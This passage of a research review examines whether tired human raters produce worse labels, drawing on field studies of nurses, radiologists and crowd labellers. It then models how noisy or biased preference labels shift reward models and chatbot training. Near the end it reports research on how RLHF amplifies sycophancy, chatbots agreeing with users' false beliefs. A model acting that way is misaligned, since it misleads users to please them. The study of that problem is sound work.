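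A Swedish study of telephone nurses largely avoids this problem. Callers describe their symptoms, and the nurse rates how urgently they need care on a five-point scale. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, collected data on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses and fixed their analysis before they saw the data. They focused on the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and nurses from both take calls from the same queue in practically random order. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours.

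Andersson's team found that tired nurses neither fell back on their usual rating for each type of complaint nor rated calls as more urgent to be safe, though the team had predicted both. A comparison of calls just before and just after breaks also showed no difference. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. In earlier data, the team had seen a pattern that resembled fatigue when they used time of day as a measure of it, but that may be because different kinds of patients call at different hours.

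The study is strong evidence against a large change in judgement over six or seven hours. Its comparison between shifts used 9,648 calls, somewhat fewer than the headline figure. The researchers did not know which ratings were correct, so nurses could have made more random mistakes without changing their average. The nurses also averaged nearly five minutes between calls, far more than many raters get between tasks.

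### The later hours of a shift

Tired workers may also work more slowly. *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) followed 332 agents at a Dutch mobile-phone company's call centre over 33,123 working days. A planning department set the agents' hours according to expected demand, so agents mostly couldn't choose to work longer on days when they felt well. When agents spent 1% more time on calls, they handled only 0.9% more calls. At that rate, an agent who went from four hours on calls to eight would handle about 87% more calls, and the average call would take about 7% longer.

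Call quality did not suffer. On longer days, slightly fewer customers called back within a week, and agents needed fewer follow-up calls to solve a problem. Perhaps agents took more care as they slowed down, or got better at dealing with that day's problems. They had some freedom to slow down, although managers tracked their speed. Raters with a strict time limit per task have less of that freedom, so tiredness could lead them to make mistakes instead. The slowdown was also larger among agents in their first year, and many rating projects last well under a year.

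These results come mainly from short days. The agents averaged 4.6 hours a day on calls, and the slowdown disappeared when Collewet and Sauermann counted hours at the workplace, including breaks. For shifts of more than eight hours, the evidence comes mostly from radiology and accidents. The 2025 review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a study in which radiologists' errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. The average is weak evidence by itself because it also depends on how many scans radiologists read in each hour, but the late peak fits research on accidents.

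In their review *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), Folkard and Tucker concluded that safety declines with more hours on duty, over successive night shifts and between one rest break and the next. Accident studies suggest that the risk at around 12 hours is twice the risk at eight. Folkard and Tucker also argued that shift length shouldn't be judged alone, because a long night shift with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one without them. Rating accuracy probably declines under the same conditions, but not by the same amount. A moment's inattention near something dangerous is often enough to cause an accident, whereas a rater whose attention lapses can reread the answer.

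### Accuracy at night

Night work combines sleep loss with the body clock's low point, and most studies of night work can't separate their effects. Laboratory tests show clearly that sleep loss alone slows people's reactions. Klein and Feltmate describe a simple test in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears, and even a three-minute version detects the effect of a short night's sleep. But pressing a button quickly is very different from deciding which of two essays is better argued, so the test can show that a rater is sleepy but not that her labels are wrong.

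The after-hours imaging review reports that accidents and injuries across industries are about 30% more common on night shifts, and about 80% more common on hospital night shifts. The increases in radiologists' serious errors are smaller in absolute terms. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, later reviewers found major discrepancies in 0.13% of daytime reports and 0.14% of overnight reports. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. That overnight rate is about 50% higher than the daytime rate, but the difference is only eight major discrepancies in every 10,000 reports.

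Other studies find no clear increase in errors. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, by Huhtanen and colleagues, found no significant overall rise in the evening or at night, though trainees made more mistakes on night shifts. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), senior doctors disagreed with 14.5% of 993 overnight reports, and the rate didn't differ significantly from hour to hour. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate rise towards morning.

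*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes a hospital where seniors corrected reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists there read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital also capped continuous work at 12 hours and gave them 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Because these conditions applied together, we can't tell which of them mattered. A labelling firm that sets the same hourly quota at night as by day can't assume it would get the same result.

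### Output over long weeks

The best support for the 48-hour week seems to come from a study of British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 weekly records of hours and output from four groups of workers, most of them women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour week.

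The result matches the Directive's limit partly because Pencavel chose 49 hours as the point where the curve could bend. He chose it because many countries adopted a 48-hour week after the war. Other points fitted the data less well, but the smooth curves he also tried flatten gradually. In separate records of 43 women cutting shell forgings, he found no clear bend. The work was heavy, and the records count output without measuring whether tired workers made worse shells.

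Rest days made a clearer difference. For the same number of weekly hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks without a free Sunday. Pencavel estimated that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he examined adjacent weeks and argued that a long week harms later work when it leaves too little time to recover. Collewet and Sauermann found no such carry-over from one day to the next among their mostly part-time agents, which is unsurprising because few of them worked long enough to become exhausted.

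Women munitions workers who alternated weekly between days and nights produced about 9% more per hour on nights, although the wartime committee that studied the factories reported poor output from women who always worked nights. Few would take this as evidence that raters label better at night, and the 49-hour threshold should be applied to labelling with the same caution.

### Which limits this evidence supports for raters

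The largest field study found that over a session of an hour or two, the threshold changed but accuracy didn't fall. For sessions of that length, a developer should therefore check for drift in one direction before assuming that raters are becoming careless. The data on Swedish nurses give no reason to expect a marked change in judgement up to about seven hours into a shift. The case for a daily limit is stronger beyond eight hours, and stronger still at night. The accuracy case for a weekly limit depends almost entirely on the munitions data, which don't measure accuracy.

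Raters may well do worse than the professionals in these studies. An English mammogram reader has specialist training, reads at least 5,000 cases a year and knows that a mistake can be fatal. A rater who is paid a few cents to compare two chatbot answers against a timer has less reason to stay careful after hundreds of comparisons, and seldom finds out whether her judgments were right. Feedback and control over pace both reduced the decline in attention in at least some studies, and many raters have neither.

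## Measuring fatigue in raters' labels

The most detailed evidence on tired raters comes from people who answered questions about street photographs at about one a second. They disagreed with the majority less and less often for roughly the first hour and a half of continuous work, then more and more often. The same researchers did not find this pattern in a second group of raters. No comparable study of preference labels has been found, so a developer who wants to know when its raters tire will have to measure it, and all the usual signs of fatigue can be misleading.

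### A million answers about street photographs

Platforms often send the same item to several raters and keep the majority's answer, so they pay for many answers that don't affect the final label. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict which answers will be in the minority, so that a platform could cancel those assignments in advance. One of its predictors is how long a rater has been working.

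The photographs came from EuroCity Persons, a set of car-camera images from 12 European countries. Raters on a professional labelling platform answered six questions about each pedestrian or rider, such as whether the figure was a human being, a statue or part of a poster. They could answer yes, no or "can't solve". Over six days in January 2023, 94 raters gave just over a million answers, averaging 0.9 seconds each, and at least five people answered nearly every question. Liao's team dropped six raters who had done very little and analysed 1,035,491 answers. The team counted an answer as a disagreement if it differed from the majority's or was "can't solve", and 4.2% of answers met this definition.

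The team then modelled the odds of a disagreement:

ln(odds) = picture + rater + question + day + b₁t + b₂t²

Here t is the number of hours the rater has worked without a pause of ten minutes or more. The terms for picture and rater allow for blurry images and less skilled raters, and the squared term lets the curve bend. In the full model, the odds ratio is 0.542 for hours and 1.212 for hours squared. The coefficients are the logarithms of these ratios, so b₁ = −0.612 and b₂ = 0.192. A curve of this shape is lowest at

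t = −b₁ / (2b₂) = 0.612 / (2 × 0.192) ≈ 1.6 hours

The curve is symmetrical, so disagreement returns to its starting level after twice that time, or about 3.2 hours.

If a rater begins a session by disagreeing with the majority on 4.2% of answers, the formula gives a rate of 2.6% after 1.6 hours, 7.6% after four hours and almost 99% after eight. The last figure is absurd, so the formula can't describe a full shift. The data also contain few long sessions. A million answers at 0.9 seconds each come to about 260 hours of labelling, or less than three hours per rater over the six days. The median session lasted 41 minutes, so most sessions ended well before the curve turns upward.

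Fitting a parabola may also exaggerate the later decline in quality, because a parabola that falls at first must eventually rise. If disagreement fell for an hour and then levelled off, the fitted curve could still show a rise. Much more data supports the early improvement, which is easy to explain, since people need some practice with the questions before they answer them consistently. The English mammogram readers also became more accurate during a session.

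### What counts as a break

The result depends on how long a pause must be before the clock restarts. Liao and colleagues tried three other definitions of that pause, but only in a simpler model without the terms for picture and rater. The times and the last column of the table follow from their published odds ratios.

| Pause that restarts the clock | Odds ratio for hours | Odds ratio for hours squared | Lowest disagreement | Back to starting level | Fall in odds at the lowest point |
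|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.519 | 1.345 | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 0.399 | 1.428 | 1.3 hours | 2.6 hours | 45% |
| 30 minutes | 0.798 | 1.071 | 1.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 0.930 | 1.016 | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 8% |

With the ten-minute definition, adding the terms for picture and rater moves the turning point from 1.3 hours to 1.6. With the 60-minute definition, "continuous" work can include a 50-minute lunch, which probably explains why the curve is so shallow. The turning point could therefore be anywhere between about 1 and 2.25 hours, so the 1.6-hour estimate is far too uncertain to justify sending raters home at that point.

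The model also assumes that a rater fully recovers during a ten-minute pause, which Liao's team didn't test. But the ten-minute definition fits the data slightly better than the other three, which is weak evidence that pauses of about that length matter.

All the times in the table are within the six hours that the Directive allows someone to work without a break. If the pattern is real, it supports shorter sessions but has little to do with a cap on weekly hours.

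Time on task also mattered much less than the rater and the picture. Liao and colleagues measured how well each version of the model separated disagreements from agreements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding hours of activity to a basic model improved the score by 0.009. Adding the rater's identity as well improved it by another 0.072, while adding the picture instead of the rater improved it by 0.138. A platform that wanted fewer disagreements would gain more from finding its blurry pictures and weaker raters than from tracking how long raters had worked.

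### A second group with no clear effect

Liao and colleagues repeated the analysis on pictures from the Zenseact Open Dataset, another collection of European street scenes. Over two days in July 2024, 18 raters gave 175,962 answers to a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian. In the full model, the odds ratios were 0.981 for hours and 1.011 for hours squared, and neither differed significantly from 1.

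The Zenseact estimates are fairly precise despite the small number of raters. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.97 to 1.06 for the squared term, which excludes the 1.212 from the EuroCity pictures. If the model is right, the Zenseact raters had at most a much flatter curve than the one for the EuroCity pictures.

Long sessions can look worse than they are when a model ignores differences between raters. The squared term was 1.103 and highly significant without a term for the rater, but it fell to 1.016 and was no longer significant once the model allowed for those differences. One would expect this if raters who disagreed more often in general also worked longer sessions. A manager who compared everyone's fourth hour with everyone's first would then have mistaken differences between raters for fatigue.

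### Self-chosen hours and majority votes

Raters in both groups chose their own hours, much as the English mammogram readers chose when to stop. The data understate fatigue if tired raters stopped early, but less so if some carried on because they needed the money. The term for the rater removes permanent differences between people, but not differences between one person's good and bad days. At the Dutch call centre, planners set the hours according to demand, which reduced this problem.

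The model adjusts for the day but not for the time of day. If people tended to start after dinner, their third hour would usually fall late in the evening, and sleepiness would look like the effect of a long session.

Using the majority's answer as the truth also hides mistakes that most raters share. If six of eleven raters are tired and mistake a cyclist on a poster for a real one, their answer counts as correct, and the five who noticed the poster are marked wrong.

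The Zenseact figures show how badly the measure can fail. Raters answered "yes" 94.1% of the time, "no" 1.3% and "can't solve" 4.6%. Every "can't solve" counted as a disagreement, so these answers made up nearly nine-tenths of the 5.2% disagreement rate. A rater who admitted that a picture was too dark was counted as disagreeing, while one who pressed "yes" without looking would probably have disagreed with the majority less than 2% of the time. If tired raters in this group fell back on "yes", fatigue would have improved their scores.

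Together, the two groups give decent evidence that raters can improve during the first hour of a session, but much weaker evidence that they get worse after two or three hours. Neither group can show what happens in the seventh hour of a shift.

### Three students and seven batches of tweets

A study of tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, at first seems to show raters tiring. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, the students worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

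Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that each of the five labels is equally likely by chance, so those values mean that two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot".

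Speed did not predict agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when kappa was stable, and kappa fell most steeply after they had stopped getting faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

The labelling itself can't have exhausted the students. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes, and the last batch was spread over a month. No limit on working time would have affected a workload that light. If the students were tired, other work was probably the cause. The largest fall in kappa, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the fifth batch, which coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the university's quarter. The seventh batch overlapped with preparations for the end of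 the semester.

Abdulmumin's team found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The team suggests that people who label at the same time have similar energy and a similar understanding of borderline cases, and recommends that raters finish each batch within a short window.

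Fully alert people could produce this pattern if their standards drifted. The most common disagreement by far was between negative and neutral, which are hard to tell apart because Setswana speakers often criticise politicians indirectly. Two students who labelled the same tweet, one in late April and the other in late May, might each have been consistent that day but used different standards.

A simpler possibility, which Abdulmumin and colleagues don't discuss, is that the three students worked together, in the same room or on a call. They may also have talked about the answers, even though the software hid their labels from one another. For each of 901 tweets, all three students entered their labels within the same minute. At nine to 20 seconds per tweet, anyone who took a short break would have fallen out of step, so it is hard to see how three people working separately could have done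 this 901 times.

If that is what happened, the high agreement at the beginning was partly an illusion. This version of kappa averages across tweets, so we can work out its value for the tweets that the students did not label within a minute of one another:

(0.757 × 3,555 − 0.98 × 901) / 2,654 ≈ 0.68

Agreement in a group that stopped working side by side could thus fall from 0.98 to about 0.68 with no change in anyone's alertness, and the actual fall between the first and last batches was about that size. The students also labelled each tweet closest together in the first two batches. The published figures don't separate the effects of working together, drifting standards and coursework, but any of these explanations fits the data better than long hours of labelling. Shared sessions might also raise agreement in the next project without making the labels more accurate.

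### Other studies that mention fatigue

In October 2026, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues published a more direct check for drift, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They had two raters judge 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. Each rater saw 80 items a second time without warning, which shows whether a rater still gives the same answer.

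One rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the changes had no clear direction. One rater switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the other switched to it twice and never away from it. Position in the sequence made little difference within a batch.

However, one rater's standard may have shifted between the first batch and the second, which the raters labelled on different days. This rater found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. A test for a rise over the rater's whole sequence fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The hidden repeats couldn't show whether the standard had changed between batches, because each repeat was in the same batch as its original. Both raters also co-wrote the paper and were judging prose style, so the result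 may not apply to people who label images for a living.

Older studies provide weaker evidence of fatigue than their wording suggests. Henley and Piorkowski (2024) write in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that raters begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they give no figures to support this. They compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes with each, so nobody labelled for a full hour. All ten produced more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first.

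Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used a stronger design in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigning 917 raters to five versions of a task. In one version, raters checked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then checked the same tweets for offensive language. Another version reversed the order. Raters marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Models also predicted the labels from the second pass less well, and Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible explanation.

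Random assignment removes the problem of who keeps working, but it doesn't separate tiredness from the order of the questions. A merely rude tweet may seem mild after 50 decisions about hate speech. Beck, Eckman and colleagues report in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that judgements change with the order in which raters see the items.

Some researchers try to exclude fatigue or assume the size of its effect. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) used only the first 50 tweets each rater labelled, partly to keep fatigue out of the results. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed a system that chooses raters according to their mood and tiredness. Mortágua simulated the raters and assumed that fatigue would worsen their performance by 2% or 4%, so those percentages shouldn't be cited as measurements of real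 people.

### Preference labels and long expert tasks

Direct evidence is missing for preference labels. No known study comparable to the EuroCity analysis uses preference labels and hours worked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats distortion by a rater's changing state as a possibility that developers should audit for.

The closest study, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), tracked raters' mouse movements while they compared pairs of answers. The raters tended to skip the later parts of the answers. Those who reread were more likely to agree with other raters, while long, looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. The study didn't measure fatigue, but it shows how a tired rater could go wrong on the question about bleach and vinegar, since the warning in one of the answers comes near the bottom. If raters skip more as a session goes on, labels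 will get worse first for answers with important information at the end.

The evidence applies even less to long expert tasks. Liao's raters spent about a second on each answer, and the Setswana students typically spent less than half a minute. A chemist who spends an afternoon on one rubric can pause and reread, and she finishes only one or two a day, so disagreement per thousand answers is a meaningless measure for her. When tired, she might check fewer sources or leave out a rare exception, and another chemist would have to read the rubric closely to notice.

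### Response time and run length

Response time is the easiest signal to collect, because the platform already records it, but it is hard to interpret. Tired people may slow down, as the Dutch call-centre agents did, or speed up by skimming. People also speed up with practice. In the 2018 tweet-labelling study, raters became faster over roughly their first 25 tweets, much too early for fatigue to be the likely cause. A long response time may also mean a hard item, careful thought or an interruption.

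The time a rater spends on a task is more useful as evidence when it is too short for the work. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at a normal speed of 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after 20 seconds hasn't read both in full. If such choices become more common late in the day, there is a real problem with the labels, though tight targets could cause it as easily as tiredness.

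Run length catches a rater who keeps pressing the same button, but the expected length depends on the mix of items. If labels come in random order, the average run is

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label. Among the positive, negative and neutral tweets in the final Setswana dataset, the shares were about 15%, 42% and 43%, which gives an average run of 1.6. The students' runs were slightly shorter than that during training and slightly longer at the end. A batch in which 55% of tweets were neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive would give 1.8 with perfectly attentive raters. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore look like autopilot.

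A rater's previous label can also make them more or less likely to give the next item the same label, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. A rater who thinks the same label can't be right three times in a row will cut runs short by mislabelling items.

This check is cleaner with preference labels. If the software randomly places the two answers on the left and right, then whatever the mix of questions, a careful rater should choose each side about half the time, and her runs of same-side choices should average two labels. A long run of "left" late in a session is suspicious. A long run of choosing the longer answer is also worth checking, although sometimes the longer answer really is better.

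### Hidden repeats and known-answer items

Hidden repeats compare a rater with herself, so they avoid confusing tired raters with raters who were always less accurate. They also work on preference labels, which have no answer key. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and one who recognises the item may just remember her earlier choice. When a label changes, the repeat doesn't show which of the two labels was the mistake. The later label may be better because she has had more practice.

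The surrounding items can change an answer too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective and got a lower score. A developer should therefore show repeats among randomly ordered items. Some repeats should appear on other days, to catch changes between batches that Zamaraeva's repeats would have missed. The developer also needs repeats from early in the session for comparison, because rested people contradict themselves as well. Zamaraeva's two raters changed 24% and 16% of their labels.

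The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If a rater changes ten answers from "harmful" to "acceptable" and ten the other way, she is merely inconsistent. If she changes eighteen to "acceptable" and two to "harmful", her standard has probably shifted.

Known-answer items are the only one of these signals that measures accuracy directly. The developer mixes in items whose correct label it already knows and checks whether raters get more of them wrong as the session continues. For a safety task, the developer needs both harmful and harmless examples so that it can count false alarms as well as misses. For preference labels, it can insert an error in the last paragraph of a good answer, which also tests whether raters still read to the end.

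Test items with undisputed answers tend to be easy, which is their main weakness as a measure of fatigue. A tired rater may still reject a recipe for chlorine gas but judge poorly between two decent answers about mortgages. Raters also learn to spot the test items, particularly when their pay depends on them, and then take care only with those. New items have to replace old ones regularly and look like ordinary work.

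Measuring one rater's accuracy with known-answer items also takes a long time. Suppose a rater gets 95% of these items right when she is fresh and 90% when she is tired, and she sees ten of them an hour. Her error rate doubles, but only from one mistake every two hours to one an hour. Nobody could distinguish that from chance in a single afternoon. The developer has to combine results from many raters and many days, comparing each rater's late hours with her own early ones.

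## Estimating what tired labels do to a model

Suppose a developer finds, using known-answer items, that its raters get 5% of labels wrong when fresh and 10% when tired. If the extra mistakes are random, they have much the same effect as a smaller dataset, and the developer can compensate by buying more labels. If tired raters all err in the same direction, more labels won't help, and training can turn a small bias into a large change in the chatbot.

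Nobody appears to have compared a model trained on tired raters' labels with one trained on rested raters' labels, so any estimate has to rely on arithmetic and on experiments in which researchers deliberately made labels wrong.

### The cost of random mistakes

Say that careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that mistakes flip a share e of the labels. A then appears as the winner in two cases: the rater preferred A and the label is right, or the rater preferred B and the label is wrong. Adding them gives:

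observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with one value of e for most of its analysis. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets e vary from pair to pair, partly because long answers are more tiring to judge and may cause more mistakes.

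Random flips pull every result towards 50%. If a new version of a chatbot truly wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, raters who flip 10% of their labels will show it winning 58% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1). The better version still wins, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 194 comparisons at 60% and about 304 at 58%.

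The same shrinkage makes training data less informative. Recovering p from the observed preference requires dividing by 1 − 2e, which also magnifies chance variation, so near an even split the number of labels needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Labels flipped | Observed win rate when the true rate is 60% | Labels needed, relative to no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1.00 |
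| 5% | 59% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.78 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.25 |

If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 27% more labels (1.56 / 1.23 = 1.27). This assumes every label comes from a tired rater. If raters work at a steady speed and get 5% of labels wrong for the first six hours and 10% wrong for the last two, the average error rate is 6.25%, and the developer needs only about 6% more labels.

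Preference labels probably start from a higher error rate. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently at rate e, they would agree (1 − e)² + e² of the time, which puts e at about 16%. The true figure is lower, because some disagreement is a matter of taste. But the higher the starting rate, the more extra labels it takes to offset a given increase in errors. Offsetting a rise from 16% to 20% takes about 28% more labels.

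### What repeated labelling can repair

A developer can also ask several raters about the same item and keep the majority's answer. Liao and colleagues give the formula for how often a majority of n raters is wrong, where n is odd and each rater errs independently with probability e:

majority error = Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are wrong. With three raters, the sum is 3e²(1 − e) + e³. If the individual error rate equals the 4.2% disagreement rate from the EuroCity pictures, the majority of three is wrong about 0.5% of the time. If tiredness doubles individual error to 8.4%, the majority is wrong about 2.0% of the time, nearly four times as often, because at least two raters must be wrong about the same item to produce a wrong majority. Using five votes brings the error back to 0.5% but requires 67% more labels.

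All of this assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of the 8.4% error rate comes from cases where every tired rater skips the last paragraph and misses the same warning. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong 4.7% of the time and a majority vote of five 4.3%, and adding more raters can't bring the error rate below 4.2%.

Mistakes can also coincide because some items are hard. If all the errors fall on a fifth of the items, and each rater gets those wrong 42% of the time, the average error rate is again 8.4%, but three votes reduce it only to 7.6%, and five to 7.1%. This pattern is closer to what Liao's team found in the street photographs, where the picture predicted disagreement better than the rater's identity or hours did.

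Extra votes even make labels worse on items that most raters get wrong. If 60% of tired raters choose the attractive page of cleaning tips because they never reach its warning about chlorine gas, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch many slips either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants compare chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the software showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to object 91% of the time. But they couldn't see the other answer then, so a check that showed both might work better.

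### How a shared lean enters the reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Turning the formula round gives the difference in reward that corresponds to an observed preference:

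r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Random flips shrink these differences without reversing them, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A true preference of 90% corresponds to a difference of 2.20. If raters flip 10% of their labels, the observed preference falls to 82% and the difference to 1.52.

A shared lean has a different effect, which Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Let f be the share of labels that come from raters in some altered state, and δ the amount by which that state raises their preference for a certain kind of answer. The pooled preference then rises by f × δ. In one of their examples, 20% of labels come from affected raters and the lean is 15 percentage points, so the pooled preference rises by three points. Between two answers that rested raters like equally, it goes from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that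 fits this exactly gives the favoured answer an advantage of:

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. If λ is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, relative to the other, by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 1 the factor is only 1.13. With λ = 0.1 it is 3.3, so a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often will now give the favoured one 77% of the time, which is 27 points above an even split, compared with three points among the raters.

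But training amplifies real differences in quality by the same rule. Suppose rested raters prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, and tiredness reduces this to 57%. With λ = 0.1, training still multiplies the short answer's odds by 17, instead of 58. A lean of this size decides the outcome only between answers that raters consider almost equally good. Length may be a partial exception, because a chatbot can always add another sentence. If each slightly longer version is about as good as the last, many small advantages could add up.

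In practice, training also stops well before it reaches the ideal that the formula describes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a penalty strength of 0.01 in its experiments, for which the formula gives a factor of more than 160,000.

Better evidence of amplification comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, collected questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers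 made sycophancy more common where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. So optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, but the researchers didn't test whether tired raters had caused that bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't have that evidence either. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but contains no measurements of tired raters, and the 20% and 15 points are illustrations. The hypothesis is also mainly about distress. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their proposed pilot would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to see whether this pattern can be measured reliably in a chatbot's answers. Testing whether raters' preferences change as they see more disturbing material would require the companies' own records. They say their hypothesis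 would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

### Why a thousand raters can count as 48

One might expect a few tired raters to disappear in a workforce of thousands. But raters often work in groups that share a site, a manager and a schedule, and the whole group may reach its eighth hour together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

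D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ measures how similar judgements are within a group, from 0 if membership makes no difference to 1 if everyone in a group answers alike. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one label provide as much information as 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48, independent raters.

Clustering makes the average lean harder to detect, though no larger. With 1,000 independent labels near an even split, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a three-point lean would be barely detectable. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, too large to distinguish that lean from chance. Hiring more people at the same five sites hardly helps, because the effective number of labels can't exceed 5 / 0.1 = 50, however large the sites grow.

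The result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for preference raters. If ρ were 0.01, the same workforce would count as about 334 independent raters.

### Which way tired raters might lean

Tired raters might choose the first answer they read, the longer one, the more confident-sounding one, or whatever label the software suggests. There is very little evidence that fatigue strengthens any of these habits.

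The available evidence suggests that fatigue does not make raters more likely to favour an answer because of its position. *Cascading Biases* (2022) examined shortcuts taken by crowdworkers who wrote questions about passages of text. The number of examples a worker had completed was almost uncorrelated with a habit of favouring the first option (0.02), and slightly negatively correlated with rushing (−0.09). But workers gain experience as well as tiredness over a long series, and the two effects could cancel out. A preference for the first answer is also the easiest bias to neutralise. If the software shuffles the two answers, a rater who picks the left one by default on a tenth of pairs is wrong on about half of those pairs. This adds at most five percentage points of random error and favours no style of answer.

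Shuffling the answers' positions on the screen doesn't remove a length bias, because it doesn't change which answer is longer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests how a bias could arise. Raters were especially likely to leave the answer they rejected partly unread, and they reread the one they chose more often. Someone who decides early and then rereads only their favourite is unlikely to notice a mistake. But the study found no link between reading less and disagreeing more. Partial reading could also favour short answers if raters give up on long ones.

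Tired raters may be more easily impressed by a confident tone, since checking a confident claim takes more effort than believing it. No study seems to have tested this.

Effort also matters when software proposes a label and the rater only has to confirm it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) starts from the hypotheses that raters correct fewer suggestions when each correction means extra work, such as answering a follow-up question, and that the first three suggestions affect how much raters trust the later ones. If effort discourages corrections, tired raters would presumably accept more wrong suggestions, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

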